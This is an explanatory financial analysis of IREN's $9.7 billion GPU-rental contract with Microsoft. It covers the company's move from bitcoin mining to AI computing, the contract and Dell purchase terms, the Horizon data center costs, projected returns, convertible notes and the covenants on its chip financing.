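# The Microsoft–IREN contract: $9.7 billion of AI computing from a former bitcoin miner

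## How a bitcoin miner came to sell computing to AI companies (2018 to October 2025)

IREN Limited is an Australian data center company that began in 2018 as a bitcoin miner called Iris Energy. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Signs $9.7 Billion Deal With Data Center Firm IREN* (2025) reports that Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to pay IREN roughly $9.7 billion over five years to use NVIDIA chips in Childress, Texas, and that the contract made Microsoft IREN's largest customer. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run AI models. People in the industry call a company that mainly rents out GPU computing a neocloud, as opposed to a general cloud company such as Microsoft.

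IREN had only a small neocloud business when it signed the contract. For the fiscal year ending 30 June 2025, IREN (2025) reported $484.6 million of revenue from bitcoin mining and $16.4 million from renting out GPUs. It also reported 2,910 megawatts (MW) of contracted grid connections in Texas and British Columbia, which largely explain what followed.

### What a mining site offers an AI data center

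Bitcoin miners run one calculation over and over, in competition with every other miner, and collect new coins when they win. They use ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), chips that perform only that calculation. Electricity makes up almost all of a mine's running costs, so miners go where electricity is cheap. IREN's first site, Canal Flats in British Columbia, had been a lumber mill. Baxtel's *IREN*, an entry in a data center directory, lists the site at 30 MW of hydroelectric power on ten acres.

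Bitcoin mines are basic buildings. Most have no spare power or cooling equipment, and no batteries or generators to keep them running through a grid failure, according to Smolaks (2025) in *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*. A miner loses little in an outage beyond the coins it would have mined. Smolaks writes that miners do have two assets that matter to AI companies, industrial land and plentiful cheap power.

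A live grid connection is valuable because a new one can take years to get. Bajarin (2025), in *From Bitcoin to AI*, notes that a large substation transformer can take two to three years to arrive, and that in important markets four years or more can pass between the first grid study and full power. Little of a mine beyond the substation can be reused for AI, though. Mining racks draw around 10 kilowatts (kW) each, while current AI racks draw 120 to 180 kW. Mines distribute power at 208 to 240 volts, but AI halls need 480 or more. Many mines have floors too weak to hold AI racks, and remote sites may lack a fast fiber line. Many miners also make money by switching off when power is scarce, whereas AI customers expect a site to be up about 99.98 percent of the time and can impose penalties or cancel if it isn't. Bajarin reckons that refitting a mining hall for AI cooling often costs nearly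 as much as building from scratch.

IREN both converted existing halls and built new ones. In British Columbia it replaced mining machines with air-cooled GPUs, with backup generators to follow. At Childress, where it had 750 MW of grid capacity, it started two new buildings, Horizon 1 and Horizon 2, designed for liquid cooling. It could not use its mining chips for AI in either place, so it had to start its GPU fleet from nothing. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Seeks AI Cloud Expansion With $9.7B Iren Deal* suggests that the switch was easy for miners because they already relied on NVIDIA GPUs, but that was true only of miners of some other cryptocurrencies, not of bitcoin miners.

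### The GB300 rack

Operators measure an AI data center by its IT load, the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. Each Horizon building has an IT load of 50 MW. On its August results call, IREN (2025) said it expected Horizon 1's total draw to average around 1.2 times the IT load and peak below 1.4 times. The building therefore needs about 60 MW from the grid on average and below 70 MW at its peak.

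The Microsoft contract uses NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that NVIDIA sells as a single unit, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. IREN says each rack draws around 135 kW, as much as thirteen mining racks. Air can't remove that much heat from so small a space. Bajarin puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 30 to 40 kW per rack. Above that, operators pump coolant through plates on the chips, which requires pipes, pumps and heat exchangers that a mining hall doesn't have.

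A mine also lacks the network that AI computing needs. The largest AI models do not fit on one GPU, so developers spread them over many, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. A slow link leaves expensive chips idle. Inside the rack, links with a total capacity of 130 terabytes a second let the 72 GPUs work as one very large GPU, according to an NVIDIA blog post on the system. Each GPU also has a connection of 800 gigabits a second for traffic beyond the rack. When one mining machine fails, the others keep running, but in a GPU cluster, Bajarin warns, a single power fluctuation can crash a training run that has been going for days.

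IREN estimated that 50 MW of IT load would support about 19,000 GB300s, or about 264 racks. At 135 kW each, those racks would draw only about 36 MW. The rest would presumably go to network switches, storage and a safety margin.

### Renting out the building or the chips

Miners with grid power had two ways of selling it to AI companies. In colocation, the miner leases out powered, cooled space and the tenant brings its own computers. IREN chose the other, buying the GPUs as well and renting them out.

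In June 2024 Core Scientific, a large American miner, agreed to host GPUs for the neocloud CoreWeave. CoreWeave also agreed to pay for converting the sites, and recovers an estimated $300 million of that through credits against its hosting fees. TeraWulf signed with Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, on 14 August 2025. TheEnergyMag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing* (2025) reported that Google agreed to guarantee $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's lease payments. In return, Google was to receive a stake in TeraWulf that Blockworks put at roughly 8 percent. Cipher Mining (2025) announced its own lease to Fluidstack on 25 September, with Google guaranteeing $1.4 billion in return for a stake of about 5.4 percent in Cipher.

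Dividing each contract's value by its years and its megawatts makes these deals comparable with the Microsoft contract. That contract covers four buildings with a combined IT load of 200 MW, according to w.media's *Neocloud provider Iren secures US$9.7bn AI cloud deal with Microsoft* (2025).

| Deal | Type | Value | Term | IT load | Revenue per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific–CoreWeave | Colocation | $3.5 billion | 12 years | about 200 MW | $1.5 million |
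| TeraWulf–Fluidstack | Colocation | $3.7 billion | 10 years | just over 200 MW | $1.8 million |
| Cipher–Fluidstack | Colocation | about $3 billion | 10 years | 168 MW | $1.8 million |
| IREN–Microsoft | GPU rental | $9.7 billion | 5 years | 200 MW | $9.7 million |

IREN's contract brings in more than five times as much per megawatt as any of the leases, and IREN needs the extra revenue because it pays for the GPUs as well as the building. For a colocation project in Texas, TeraWulf expected to spend $8 million to $10 million per MW of IT load, according to TheEnergyMag's *TeraWulf Expands AI Infrastructure With $9.5 Billion Fluidstack Joint Venture* (2025). (A bitcoin mine costs a few hundred thousand dollars per MW, by Bajarin's figures.) In August 2025 IREN bought 1,200 GB300s for $96 million, as TheEnergyMag's *IREN Discloses $20M Settlement With NYDIG, Expands GPU Fleet* (2025) reported.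 That is $80,000 each, or about $30 million per MW at 380 GPUs per MW. The $5.8 billion order that IREN later placed with Dell for the Microsoft contract comes to $29 million per MW. Including a building similar to TeraWulf's, a company that rents out GPUs spends close to $40 million per MW, compared with $10 million or less for a landlord.

On its August call, IREN said colocation often took more than seven years to repay its capital, compared with about two years for GPUs alone and three to four for GPUs and the data center together. The Microsoft contract looks slower to repay than those GPU estimates. Its revenue would take about three years to cover the chips and about four to cover the chips and building, before any running costs. IREN's August figures reflected much shorter contracts, and Microsoft seems to have got a lower yearly price, relative to the cost of the chips, in exchange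 for committing to five years.

Under a colocation lease, the tenant bears the risk that the chips will lose value. The landlord's main worry is whether the tenant will keep paying, which is why Google's guarantees mattered so much to TeraWulf and Cipher. A landlord can still end up with an outdated building. Smolaks notes that NVIDIA plans to ship racks of more than 500 kW by the end of 2027, and IREN designed Horizon 1 for up to 200 kW. A GPU owner runs that risk too, and also the risk that rents fall before the chips have paid for themselves. A long contract with a solid customer removes much of the risk for as long as it lasts. But if the contract lasts two years and the chips take two years to pay back, all of the profit depends on what the next customer will pay.

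### From the 2022 default to 23,000 GPUs

IREN had already been through a fall in the price of mining hardware. Brothers Daniel and William Roberts founded the company in 2018 and began mining the next year, according to Fortune's *IREN*. After failing to list it in Australia, they took it public on the Nasdaq in November 2021, at the peak of a boom in technology stocks and crypto, according to The Nightly's *Iren*.

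The same year, two of its subsidiaries borrowed $105 million from the bitcoin finance company NYDIG to buy about 35,000 mining machines, which they pledged as collateral. According to TheEnergyMag's *NYDIG, IREN Reach Confidential Settlement After Failed Appeal and Looming Examination* (2025), the subsidiaries paid other IREN companies a fixed rate to house the machines and leased the machines' output back to IREN, also at a fixed rate. Through 2022, the subsidiaries earned about $50 a day per petahash per second (a unit of mining speed) against costs of about $41, while market rates ranged from $60 to $240. The difference between the market rate and the lease rate went to the rest of the group, and the subsidiaries that owed the money had almost nothing to spare.

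Bitcoin mining slumped in 2022. Miners had borrowed as much as $4 billion against their equipment, which lost up to 85 percent of its value in about a year, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. On 2 November, IREN warned that its subsidiaries could default and said it would not support them further without a refinancing agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Bitcoin Miner Iris Flags Risk of Default on $103 Million of Debt* (2022). The subsidiaries were making about $2 million a month in gross profit but owed $7 million a month, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crypto firm Iris Energy defaults on some of its debts*. They missed the payment due on 8 November, and the machines stopped running.

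The loans were non-recourse, so the lender could claim the machines but not the parent company's other assets. The dispute still lasted nearly three years. The accounting firm PwC, as receiver, sold the machines in a weak market. A Canadian court then ruled that the leases should be void as "fraudulent conveyances", because they had kept the subsidiaries from ever earning enough to repay. PwC then sought permission to question the Roberts brothers in Australia. IREN lost an appeal against this in April 2025 and an urgent application in June, and settled before the questioning took place. It paid $20 million to end claims over $107.8 million of defaulted debt, interest and late fees. IREN's shareholders fared much better than the lender, and anyone asked to lend against IREN's GPUs would have had reason to want more security than the chips.

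IREN, then called Iris Energy, bought its first GPUs while that litigation was still running. In August 2023 it ordered 248 NVIDIA H100s for about $10 million, partly to test whether its data centers suited AI work, and said mining was still its core business (Iris Energy, 2023). Six months later it ordered 568 more for $22 million (Iris Energy, 2024), and it changed its name to IREN that year. It had 1,900 GPUs by June 2025, and orders in August raised the planned total to 10,900. On 22 September it announced that it had bought another 12,400 for about $674 million, more than its revenue in the previous fiscal year (IREN, 2025).

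That made 23,000 GPUs operating or on order. On 7 October, IREN (2025) repeated its target of more than $500 million in annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) from them by the end of March 2026. IREN calculates ARR as the hourly price of a GPU multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, plus storage and extras. The figure is an estimate of what the fleet could earn, not the revenue recorded in the accounts. Customers had signed contracts worth about $225 million a year for 11,000 of the GPUs, or $2.33 per GPU per hour. To reach the target, IREN had to rent out the other 12,000 at an average of about $2.60 an hour.

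In August IREN was still talking to possible customers about both colocation and cloud contracts for the Horizon buildings, although Daniel Roberts made it fairly clear that he preferred cloud. He told analysts that a three-year payback was "pretty compelling", particularly with lenders willing to finance the full price of the GPUs. He also said that other companies promised capacity by a certain date and rarely delivered, whereas IREN had "never missed a milestone" in bitcoin mining.

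### Why Microsoft was renting

Microsoft had been rapidly expanding its own data centers. At its peak, it accounted for more than 60 percent of new leasing by the largest cloud companies, according to research by SemiAnalysis reported in The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers*. In mid-2024 it stopped signing new leases, and it also froze 1.5 gigawatts of its own construction planned for 2025 and 2026. OpenAI was moving much of its training to other providers, and SemiAnalysis judged that demand for Microsoft's own AI products was weaker than expected.

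By the autumn of 2025 Microsoft was short of space, and the freeze had probably made that worse. It had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds by early November, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). About $23 billion of that was for Nscale, a British startup, which was to provide about 200,000 GB300s in the UK, Norway, Portugal and Texas. Nebius had a contract valued at $19.4 billion. BeBeez reported that the total had nearly doubled since early October. IREN's contract made up about a sixth of the $60 billion.

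Microsoft seems to have been short of data centers rather than chips. BeBeez also reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said the company had GPUs to spare, while Bloomberg described it as struggling to get data centers. Bajarin, writing nine days after the IREN deal, still expected miners to have more success with neoclouds than with the biggest cloud companies, whose standard designs leave little room for converted mines. Horizon, however, was new construction, and IREN could offer Microsoft one liquid-cooled building close to completion and a second under way, on a site that already had power.

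## What Microsoft, IREN and Dell agreed (November 2025)

On 2 November 2025 an IREN subsidiary, IE US Hardware 3 Inc., signed two contracts within an hour of each other, one to rent GPUs to Microsoft and one to buy them from Dell. IREN's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to shareholders dated the next day, values the Microsoft contract at about $9.7 billion through 2031 and the Dell order at about $5.8 billion. IREN published the contracts in February 2026 as attachments to its *Form 10-Q*, the report for the December quarter. It blacked out the hourly price, the number of GPUs and the delivery dates, but the remaining figures are enough to work out the price and the number of GPUs.

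### 76,032 GPUs at $2.90 an hour

IREN owns and runs the buildings and the chips, and Microsoft pays by the hour for access to the GPUs rather than leasing either. The contract has four tranches, one for each of the buildings Horizon 1 to 4. Their terms average five years, and each starts when Microsoft accepts that tranche's GPUs and ends in 2031. IREN aimed to deliver all four during 2026, and it handed over Horizon 1 that August, according to The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026).

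The four tranches add up to exactly $9,664,199,424. On IREN's results call of 6 November, transcribed in MarketBeat's *IREN Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2025), Daniel Roberts put the number of GPUs at 76,000, or about 19,000 per building. With 264 racks of 72 GPUs in each of the four buildings, the exact number would be 76,032. Dividing the contract value by 76,032 GPUs and the 43,830 hours in five years gives exactly $2.90 per GPU-hour.

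IREN has not disclosed the price, but that seems unlikely to be a coincidence. The contract's estimated monthly bill, $161,180,236.80, also equals exactly 731 hours at the same price. At $2.90, Microsoft pays about a quarter more than the average of $2.33 that IREN's earlier customers had agreed to pay for GPUs in a largely air-cooled fleet.

Microsoft owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. Its standard purchase terms, which form part of the contract, would have let it cancel "with or without cause", but the two companies agreed that this clause would not apply.

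### The prepayment

Microsoft prepays 20 percent of each tranche's value shortly before the delivery date, a total of $1.93 billion across all four tranches. IREN pays no interest on this money and credits all of it to Microsoft after the first 24 months of each tranche, spread evenly over the rest of the term. Microsoft therefore pays the full hourly price for two years and about two-thirds of it for the next three.

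| Service year | Monthly payment | Paid in the period | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | none | $1.93 billion | $1.93 billion |
| 1 | $161 million | $1.93 billion | $3.87 billion |
| 2 | $161 million | $1.93 billion | $5.80 billion |
| 3 | $107 million | $1.29 billion | $7.09 billion |
| 4 | $107 million | $1.29 billion | $8.37 billion |
| 5 | $107 million | $1.29 billion | $9.66 billion |

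The table uses the contract's estimates and treats the four tranches as if they started together. In practice, each has its own start date, so the payments will overlap. The value of the service stays level at about $1.93 billion a year, which IREN rounds up to $1.94 billion of ARR.

By the end of the second year, Microsoft will have paid IREN the full cost of the Dell order. The prepayment works as an interest-free loan from the customer. IREN holds it for an average of about three and a half years, and borrowing the same amount for that long at 6 percent interest would cost about $400 million. But in year three, IREN's cash income falls by a third while its running costs stay the same.

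### Tests, delays and cancellation

IREN must test each tranche before handing it over, checking the GPUs for faults, the memory for errors and the network for speed. It sends the results to Microsoft, which then has five days to run its own tests. If Microsoft finds a fault, IREN has 15 business days to fix it and resubmit, repeating this until the tranche passes. If Microsoft doesn't respond, the tranche counts as accepted. Billing starts once Microsoft has accepted a minimum share of a tranche's GPUs, and covers only those accepted.

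IREN normally may not deliver the third or fourth tranche until the first two are running as a single cluster. A technical problem in joining the Horizon 1 and 2 buildings could therefore delay the second half of the contract, although Microsoft cannot penalize IREN for a delay caused by following this rule.

For other delays, IREN owes Microsoft a credit for each late day, equal to a percentage of the daily bill. IREN redacted the percentage. A full day's bill for one building is about $1.3 million. If the delay outlasts a grace period, whose length is also redacted, Microsoft may cancel that tranche and get its prepayment back, while the other tranches continue. Microsoft can also agree to a new date, but the credits keep accruing. If IREN misses a new date set beyond the grace period, the tranche ends automatically unless both sides agree otherwise. Microsoft has no other remedy for lateness.

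IREN gets extra time, without owing credits, if NVIDIA fails to supply the chips as planned and IREN can document that it ordered enough of them early enough. It also gets extra time for delays caused by Microsoft and for events such as natural disasters or industry-wide shortages. IREN bears the risk of ordinary construction problems.

If service starts late, the end dates move back so that IREN still collects the full contract value. A delay therefore mostly postpones Microsoft's payments, as long as Microsoft doesn't cancel.

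Once a tranche is running, Microsoft has few ways to terminate. Missing the service levels, which IREN redacted but which would cover matters such as uptime, does not count as a material breach. IREN has 60 days to fix any other material breach before Microsoft can terminate and reclaim any prepayment IREN has not yet credited. If Microsoft stops paying and ignores a 30-day notice, IREN can terminate and demand the rest of the contract value.

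IREN may also pledge its rights under the contract as collateral for loans, and it must try to get its lenders to let Microsoft take over the loan payments and keep the service running if the subsidiary goes bankrupt. IREN may transfer the contract to a company that buys it, as long as the buyer isn't Amazon, Oracle or Alphabet.

### The Dell order

Dell's price covers the GPUs as well as servers, InfiniBand networking, cabling, software, licenses and installation services (IREN, 2025). It works out to about $76,000 for each of the 76,032 GPUs.

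Dell planned to ship in four phases from March 2026, with payment due 30 days after each shipment or invoice, whichever came later. IREN cannot cancel, reschedule or return the order without Dell's consent. Dell promised only "commercially reasonable efforts" to meet its shipping dates. Dell required a signed copy of the Microsoft contract by 5 November, and either side could drop the order if it did not arrive.

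IREN Limited, the parent company, unconditionally guaranteed the subsidiary's payments, so Dell can pursue the whole group for payment. NYDIG had no such guarantee when IREN's mining subsidiaries defaulted in 2022. Dell seems to have treated the sale largely as a credit decision, since its global chief credit officer signed for the company.

IREN must pay Dell 30 days after the chips ship, but Microsoft's monthly payments start only after acceptance. If the chips arrive on time and the building is late, IREN has to pay for chips it can't yet use. One building's share of the Dell order, a quarter of the total, is about $1.45 billion, and Microsoft's prepayment would cover about $480 million of it. If Microsoft then cancelled the tranche, IREN would have to refund the $480 million and would still owe Dell the full price. IREN would also need to find another customer for the 19,000 GPUs. That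 might not be difficult in a shortage, but the new customer would probably have weaker credit.

### What the Horizon buildings cost

IREN estimated that Horizon 1 to 4 would cost $14 million to $16 million per MW of IT load, or $2.8 billion to $3.2 billion in all. The basic data center accounts for $9 million to $11 million per MW, close to TeraWulf's budget for its colocation buildings in Texas. This basic design includes enough duplicate equipment for IREN to maintain any part of the power or cooling system without switching off the computers.

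Another $3 million per MW pays for two design changes. One is a network that can join 100 MW of GPUs, or two buildings, into a single cluster for training very large models. The other is support for racks of 130 to 200 kW, so that the buildings can take denser chips later. Kent Draper, IREN's chief commercial officer, told analysts that not every future customer would need the 100 MW network.

IREN was paying the last $2 million per MW, or about $400 million over 200 MW, to build faster so that all four buildings would be ready in 2026.

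### Five years of revenue against the outlay

IREN expects an 85 percent project EBITDA margin from the contract, which is the share of revenue left after power, repairs, staff and other direct running costs, but before head office costs, interest and tax. That would leave about $8.2 billion over the whole term. The chips and buildings cost $8.6 billion to $9.0 billion, so even if IREN achieves that margin, the contract would fall $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion short of covering them.

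The margin is an estimate, but it looks plausible. It leaves about $290 million a year for running costs. Based on IREN's earlier figure for average power use, the four buildings should draw about 240 MW from the grid. At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $105 million a year. The rest has to cover staff, repairs, insurance and other running costs. Each percentage point below the estimated margin would cost IREN about $97 million over the term.

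At full service, IREN would need a little over five years to earn back its outlay, compared with the three to four years it had talked of in August for GPUs and data center together. But the buildings will still be standing in 2031, and IREN would break even before overhead, interest and tax if they were then worth only about a quarter of what they cost. Any return beyond that would depend on the next tenant.

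### Management's returns

On the November call, IREN's chief financial officer, Anthony Lewis, gave much better-looking figures. He described the return on the $5.8 billion of chips alone and treated the buildings as a separate business that charges the GPU business rent. Roberts said the rent was a market rate of $130 per kW per month, rising over time. For 200 MW, the rent starts at $312 million a year.

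Lewis gave internal rates of return, which are yearly returns that account for when money goes out and comes back. They depend heavily on how much IREN borrows against the chips and what the chips are worth after the contract.

| Borrowed against the chips | Value of chips after the contract | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Zero | Low double digits |
| Nothing | 20 percent of cost | High teens |
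| $2.5 billion | Zero | About 25–30 percent |
| $3 billion | Zero | About 10 points higher |
| $2.5–3 billion | 20 percent of cost | 35–50 percent |

Without borrowing, the deal earns a reasonable return. After the prepayment, IREN still needs $3.87 billion for the chips. After running costs and the notional rent, it has about $1.33 billion a year left for two years and $0.68 billion a year for the next three. If service started as soon as IREN paid Dell, the return would be about 10 percent a year, or between 18 and 19 percent with a 20 percent resale value. If Microsoft paid in equal installments instead of prepaying a fifth of the money, the return without resale value would be below 6 percent.

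Borrowing raises the return because IREN puts in less of its own money and keeps whatever the chips earn above the interest. Lewis's main case included $1.4 billion of shareholders' money in the chips. IREN later arranged a $3.6 billion loan, which together with the prepayment covered 95 percent of the cost (IREN, 2026). IREN now has so little of its own money in the chips that a percentage return on it no longer means much. Roberts spoke on the call of returns above 35 percent, but by Lewis's figures IREN could reach that only if it borrowed more than the $2.5 billion it was then targeting, or if the chips had some resale value.

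The chips can earn a decent return while the project as a whole fails to pay for itself by 2031 because the chip returns include only a notional rent, not the full cost of the buildings. Five years of rent at the starting rate comes to $1.56 billion, about half that cost. On the call, Roberts criticized colocation leases because landlords struggle to get their equity back during the contract and have to rely on finding another tenant. By IREN's own numbers, Horizon has a similar problem after five years rather than fifteen.

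The margin is thin. Of the $2.90 hourly price, about 44 cents goes to running costs, 47 cents to the notional rent, and $1.74 to the cost of the chips spread over five years. That leaves about 25 cents for interest, overhead, tax and profit.

### What the chips may be worth in 2031

Lewis's base case cautiously assumes the GPUs will be worth nothing after the contract. Roberts thought IREN might be able to run them for some years afterward, as operators had done with NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020. Older GPUs still work, and many customers don't need the newest ones.

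A working chip can still be worth very little. To justify a resale value of 20 percent, or about $15,000 per GPU, a buyer planning to run the chips for two more years would need to charge about $1.77 an hour, around 60 percent of what Microsoft pays. That assumes the same running costs and rent, a customer for every hour and no interest payments. If a five-year-old GB300 rented for less than about 90 cents an hour, the income would not cover its power, upkeep and space.

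The main argument for a short life is how quickly NVIDIA replaces its products. The Microsoft contract already includes a procedure for switching to the next generation, the VR200, if Microsoft asks at least four months before a delivery date. Neither side has to agree to a switch, and if they can't agree on a price, Microsoft must take the GB300s. Dell's standard warranty terms also support this argument, because when Dell refunds equipment it can't repair, it writes the value down to zero over five years. Warranty cover for years four and five of the GB300 servers was optional, so IREN would have to buy it or risk paying for more of the repairs itself.

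Newer chips could also make the old ones worth replacing before they wear out. A building has a fixed amount of power, so if a new GPU does more work per kilowatt, IREN gives up income by keeping an old one running. Horizon can support somewhat denser racks than the GB300's, but not the racks of more than 500 kW that NVIDIA has planned. IREN told analysts that it didn't yet know how much of the networking equipment it could reuse with later chips.

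The values of the chips and the buildings may partly offset each other. If powered data centers are still scarce in 2031, IREN should easily find a tenant for Horizon, but the space will be too valuable to fill with old GPUs for long. A general surplus of computing would be worse for IREN, because rents for the buildings and the chips would fall together just as Microsoft's payments ended.

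## How IREN financed the chips and buildings (October 2025 to August 2026)

The chips and buildings for the Microsoft contract cost $8.6 billion to $9.0 billion, and Microsoft's prepayment covers $1.93 billion of that. IREN borrowed $3.6 billion against the chips. It paid for the buildings with its own cash, much of which came from selling convertible notes. Anthony Lewis told analysts in February 2026 that IREN would look for separate loans against Horizon 1 to 4 once they came online, according to MarketBeat's *IREN Q2 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

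### Convertible notes

A convertible note is a loan to a company that the lender may exchange for shares at a set price. The lender takes the shares if their price rises far enough, and otherwise gets its money back. Lenders accept low interest in return for this choice, which is worth more to them when the share price moves around more. IREN's share price rose from $38.85 on 3 March 2026 to $55.15 on 11 May.

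IREN sold $1.0 billion of these notes at zero interest in October 2025, shortly before it signed with Microsoft. It sold about $2.3 billion more in December and $3.0 billion in May 2026. The three issues total about $6.3 billion, more than the price of the Dell order.

The May notes pay 1.00 percent interest a year and mature on 1 December 2033 (IREN, 2026). Each $1,000 of notes converts into 13.6848 shares, or $73.07 a share, which was 32.5 percent above the market price when IREN sold the notes. If every holder converted, IREN would owe about 41 million shares or their value in cash.

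Existing shareholders lose out if the share price is far above $73.07 at conversion, because IREN would then hand over shares worth much more than the debt they cancel. To limit this loss, IREN paid seven banks $201.3 million for an option known as a capped call. On conversion, the banks pay IREN the difference between $73.07 and the market price, up to a cap of $110.30. Shareholders still bear the cost of any rise above the cap.

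| Share price at the end of 2033 | Noteholders' gain above $3.0 billion | Banks pay IREN | Cost left to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | none | none | none |
| $90 | $0.70 billion | $0.70 billion | none |
| $110.30 | $1.53 billion | $1.53 billion | none |
| $150 | $3.16 billion | $1.53 billion | $1.63 billion |
| $200 | $5.21 billion | $1.53 billion | $3.68 billion |

In exchange, IREN pays $30 million a year in interest. An ordinary loan at 9 percent, the rate IREN accepted that August to finance other chips, would cost $270 million a year. Over the seven and a half years to maturity, the notes save about $1.8 billion, or $1.6 billion after the price of the capped call. Ignoring the timing of the payments, the ordinary loan would have been better for shareholders only if the shares are above about $150 at maturity, nearly three times their price in May.

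A bigger danger for IREN is that its shares don't rise enough. If they are below $73.07 in December 2033, noteholders will want their $3.0 billion back in cash, about two years after Microsoft's last payment. IREN would probably have to borrow again to pay them, after seven years in which its shares had disappointed investors. From June 2030, IREN may redeem the notes early if the share price has stayed above about $95 for long enough, and holders would then convert them into shares rather than take back their original money. In late 2025, IREN paid holders to convert part of its older notes, due in 2029 and 2030, into shares.

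The notes are unsecured debts of the parent company, so a subsidiary's lenders have first claim on that subsidiary's chips and income. However, if a significant subsidiary defaults on $125 million or more of borrowing, the noteholders may be able to demand immediate repayment. In 2022 IREN could let two mining subsidiaries default without causing the rest of the group to fail, but a default on the Microsoft chip debt could quickly leave the parent facing demands to repay $3.0 billion.

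### The $6 billion share-sale program

On 4 March 2026 IREN registered up to $6 billion of new shares for sale through an at-the-market program, in which banks gradually sell shares on the stock exchange at the current market price. IREN doesn't have to sell any. It pays no interest on the money it raises and never has to repay it, but each sale leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

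The $6 billion program replaced a $1 billion one that IREN had used up by selling 66.7 million shares at an average of about $15 each. At the 3 March closing price of $38.85 (prospectus, IREN 2026), the same number of shares would have raised $2.6 billion. Selling the full $6 billion at that price would create about 154 million new shares.

Raising $1 billion this way would take nearly 26 million shares, while converting $1 billion of the May notes would take fewer than 14 million. The notes dilute shareholders less because their conversion price was set above IREN's share price, which had already risen. But IREN would have to repay the notes if its shares don't reach the conversion price.

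IREN was also raising money for much more than the Microsoft contract. In March, it expected to spend about $3.5 billion on further chip orders in the second half of 2026. It said only that the proceeds of the May notes were for general corporate purposes, so outsiders can't tell how much of that money, if any, went to the Horizon buildings.

### The $3.6 billion chip financing

In November 2025 IREN planned to borrow at least $2.5 billion against the Microsoft chips. By 5 February 2026 it had commitments from Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan for $3.6 billion, and announced that it had "secured" the financing at less than 6 percent. According to a footnote in the announcement, this depended on final documents, market interest rates and other closing conditions. Latham & Watkins, the lenders' law firm, also described the financing as a commitment in *Latham Advises on US$3.6 Billion GPU Financing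 for IREN Limited* (2026).

IREN signed the final agreements on 29 May 2026. The banks had originally committed to a single delayed-draw loan, one that the borrower draws in portions as it needs the money. The final financing had two parts:

| | Delayed-draw loan | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1.5 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Interest | SOFR plus 2.25 percent | 5.96 percent, fixed |

SOFR, the secured overnight financing rate, is the benchmark rate for borrowing dollars. The notes are due in December 2031, the year the Microsoft contract ends. In August IREN (2026) reported an average interest rate of 6.0 percent before fees, slightly above the rate it announced in February. That implies a rate of just over 6 percent on the loan and SOFR of about 3.8 percent. Unless IREN has hedged the loan, each percentage-point rise in SOFR would add $15 million to annual interest once the loan is fully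 drawn.

Being able to draw the loan later suits the Dell order, which IREN pays for in phases. If IREN had borrowed everything in May, it would have paid interest on money for chips that hadn't arrived.

The lenders hold the GPUs and the payments due from Microsoft as collateral. The debt has investment-grade ratings, which credit agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. Many insurers and pension funds can buy little or no debt below that grade. Microsoft's promise to pay is probably the main reason for the ratings, since the chips will lose much of their value before the debt falls due.

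### How much room the covenants leave

The agreements require a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.05, meaning IREN must have at least $1.05 in cash available to pay lenders for every dollar of interest and principal due in the same period. A borrower that falls below such a minimum usually either has to stop passing cash to its parent company or is in default.

A rough calculation shows how closely the contract meets that test. It assumes that all four tranches start together, that IREN achieves its 85 percent project EBITDA margin, and that it repays $3.6 billion at 6 percent interest in five equal annual payments. The calculation is illustrative because IREN's actual repayment schedule and internal charges differ.

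| Per year | Years 1–2 | Years 3–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's payments | $1,934 million | $1,289 million |
| Running costs | $290 million | $290 million |
| Cash before debt payments | $1,644 million | $999 million |
| Interest and principal | $855 million | $855 million |
| Coverage ratio | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Coverage ratio after $312 million of internal rent | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Coverage drops in the third year because IREN starts deducting the prepayment from Microsoft's bills. The last row deducts the notional rent for the buildings. If that rent were deducted before the debt payments, IREN could not afford equal repayments in year three.

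IREN therefore probably repays more in the first two years. Lewis said in February that repayments would match the contract's profile and clear the debt over the five-year term. If repayments were set to keep the coverage ratio constant, it would be about 1.5 before rent and 1.1 after it. In the second case, IREN would pay lenders almost $1.2 billion a year at first and about $600 million a year later.

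After rent, the ratio of 1.1 is only slightly above 1.05. In years three to five, a shortfall of about $50 million a year would bring it down to 1.05, and running costs 17 percent above plan would be enough to cause that shortfall. The lenders may have required IREN to pay them before it pays rent, which would give it much more room. IREN pays the rent to itself, so it could accept the delay.

The agreements also contain a trigger at a loan-to-cost ratio of 65 percent. If IREN drew the full $3.6 billion, the debt would be about 62 percent of the $5.8 billion Dell order, so IREN could borrow only about $170 million more against the same equipment before reaching the trigger. The ratio is based on what the chips cost, so a fall in their resale price, like the one for mining machines in 2022, wouldn't affect it.

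### The parent guarantee

The parent company gave the lenders a limited guarantee. If Microsoft rejects or terminates a tranche, IREN must first look for another customer for the chips. If the new income doesn't cover that tranche's debt, the parent pays the shortfall.

The guarantee divides the risk fairly sensibly, because the lenders can judge whether Microsoft will pay but can't make IREN finish a building on time. Without the guarantee, a late cooling system could have left the lenders with 19,000 GPUs and no customer.

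One building's share of the chip debt is a quarter, or $900 million. Assuming the same equal repayments, a replacement customer would have to pay about $1.72 per GPU-hour, for every hour, to cover the building's debt payments and running costs, or about $2.19 with internal rent included. Microsoft pays $2.90. At $1.50, IREN would fall short by about $36 million a year before rent, or $180 million over five years. It would also have to return Microsoft's $480 million prepayment for that building and keep making debt payments while the chips sat idle between customers.

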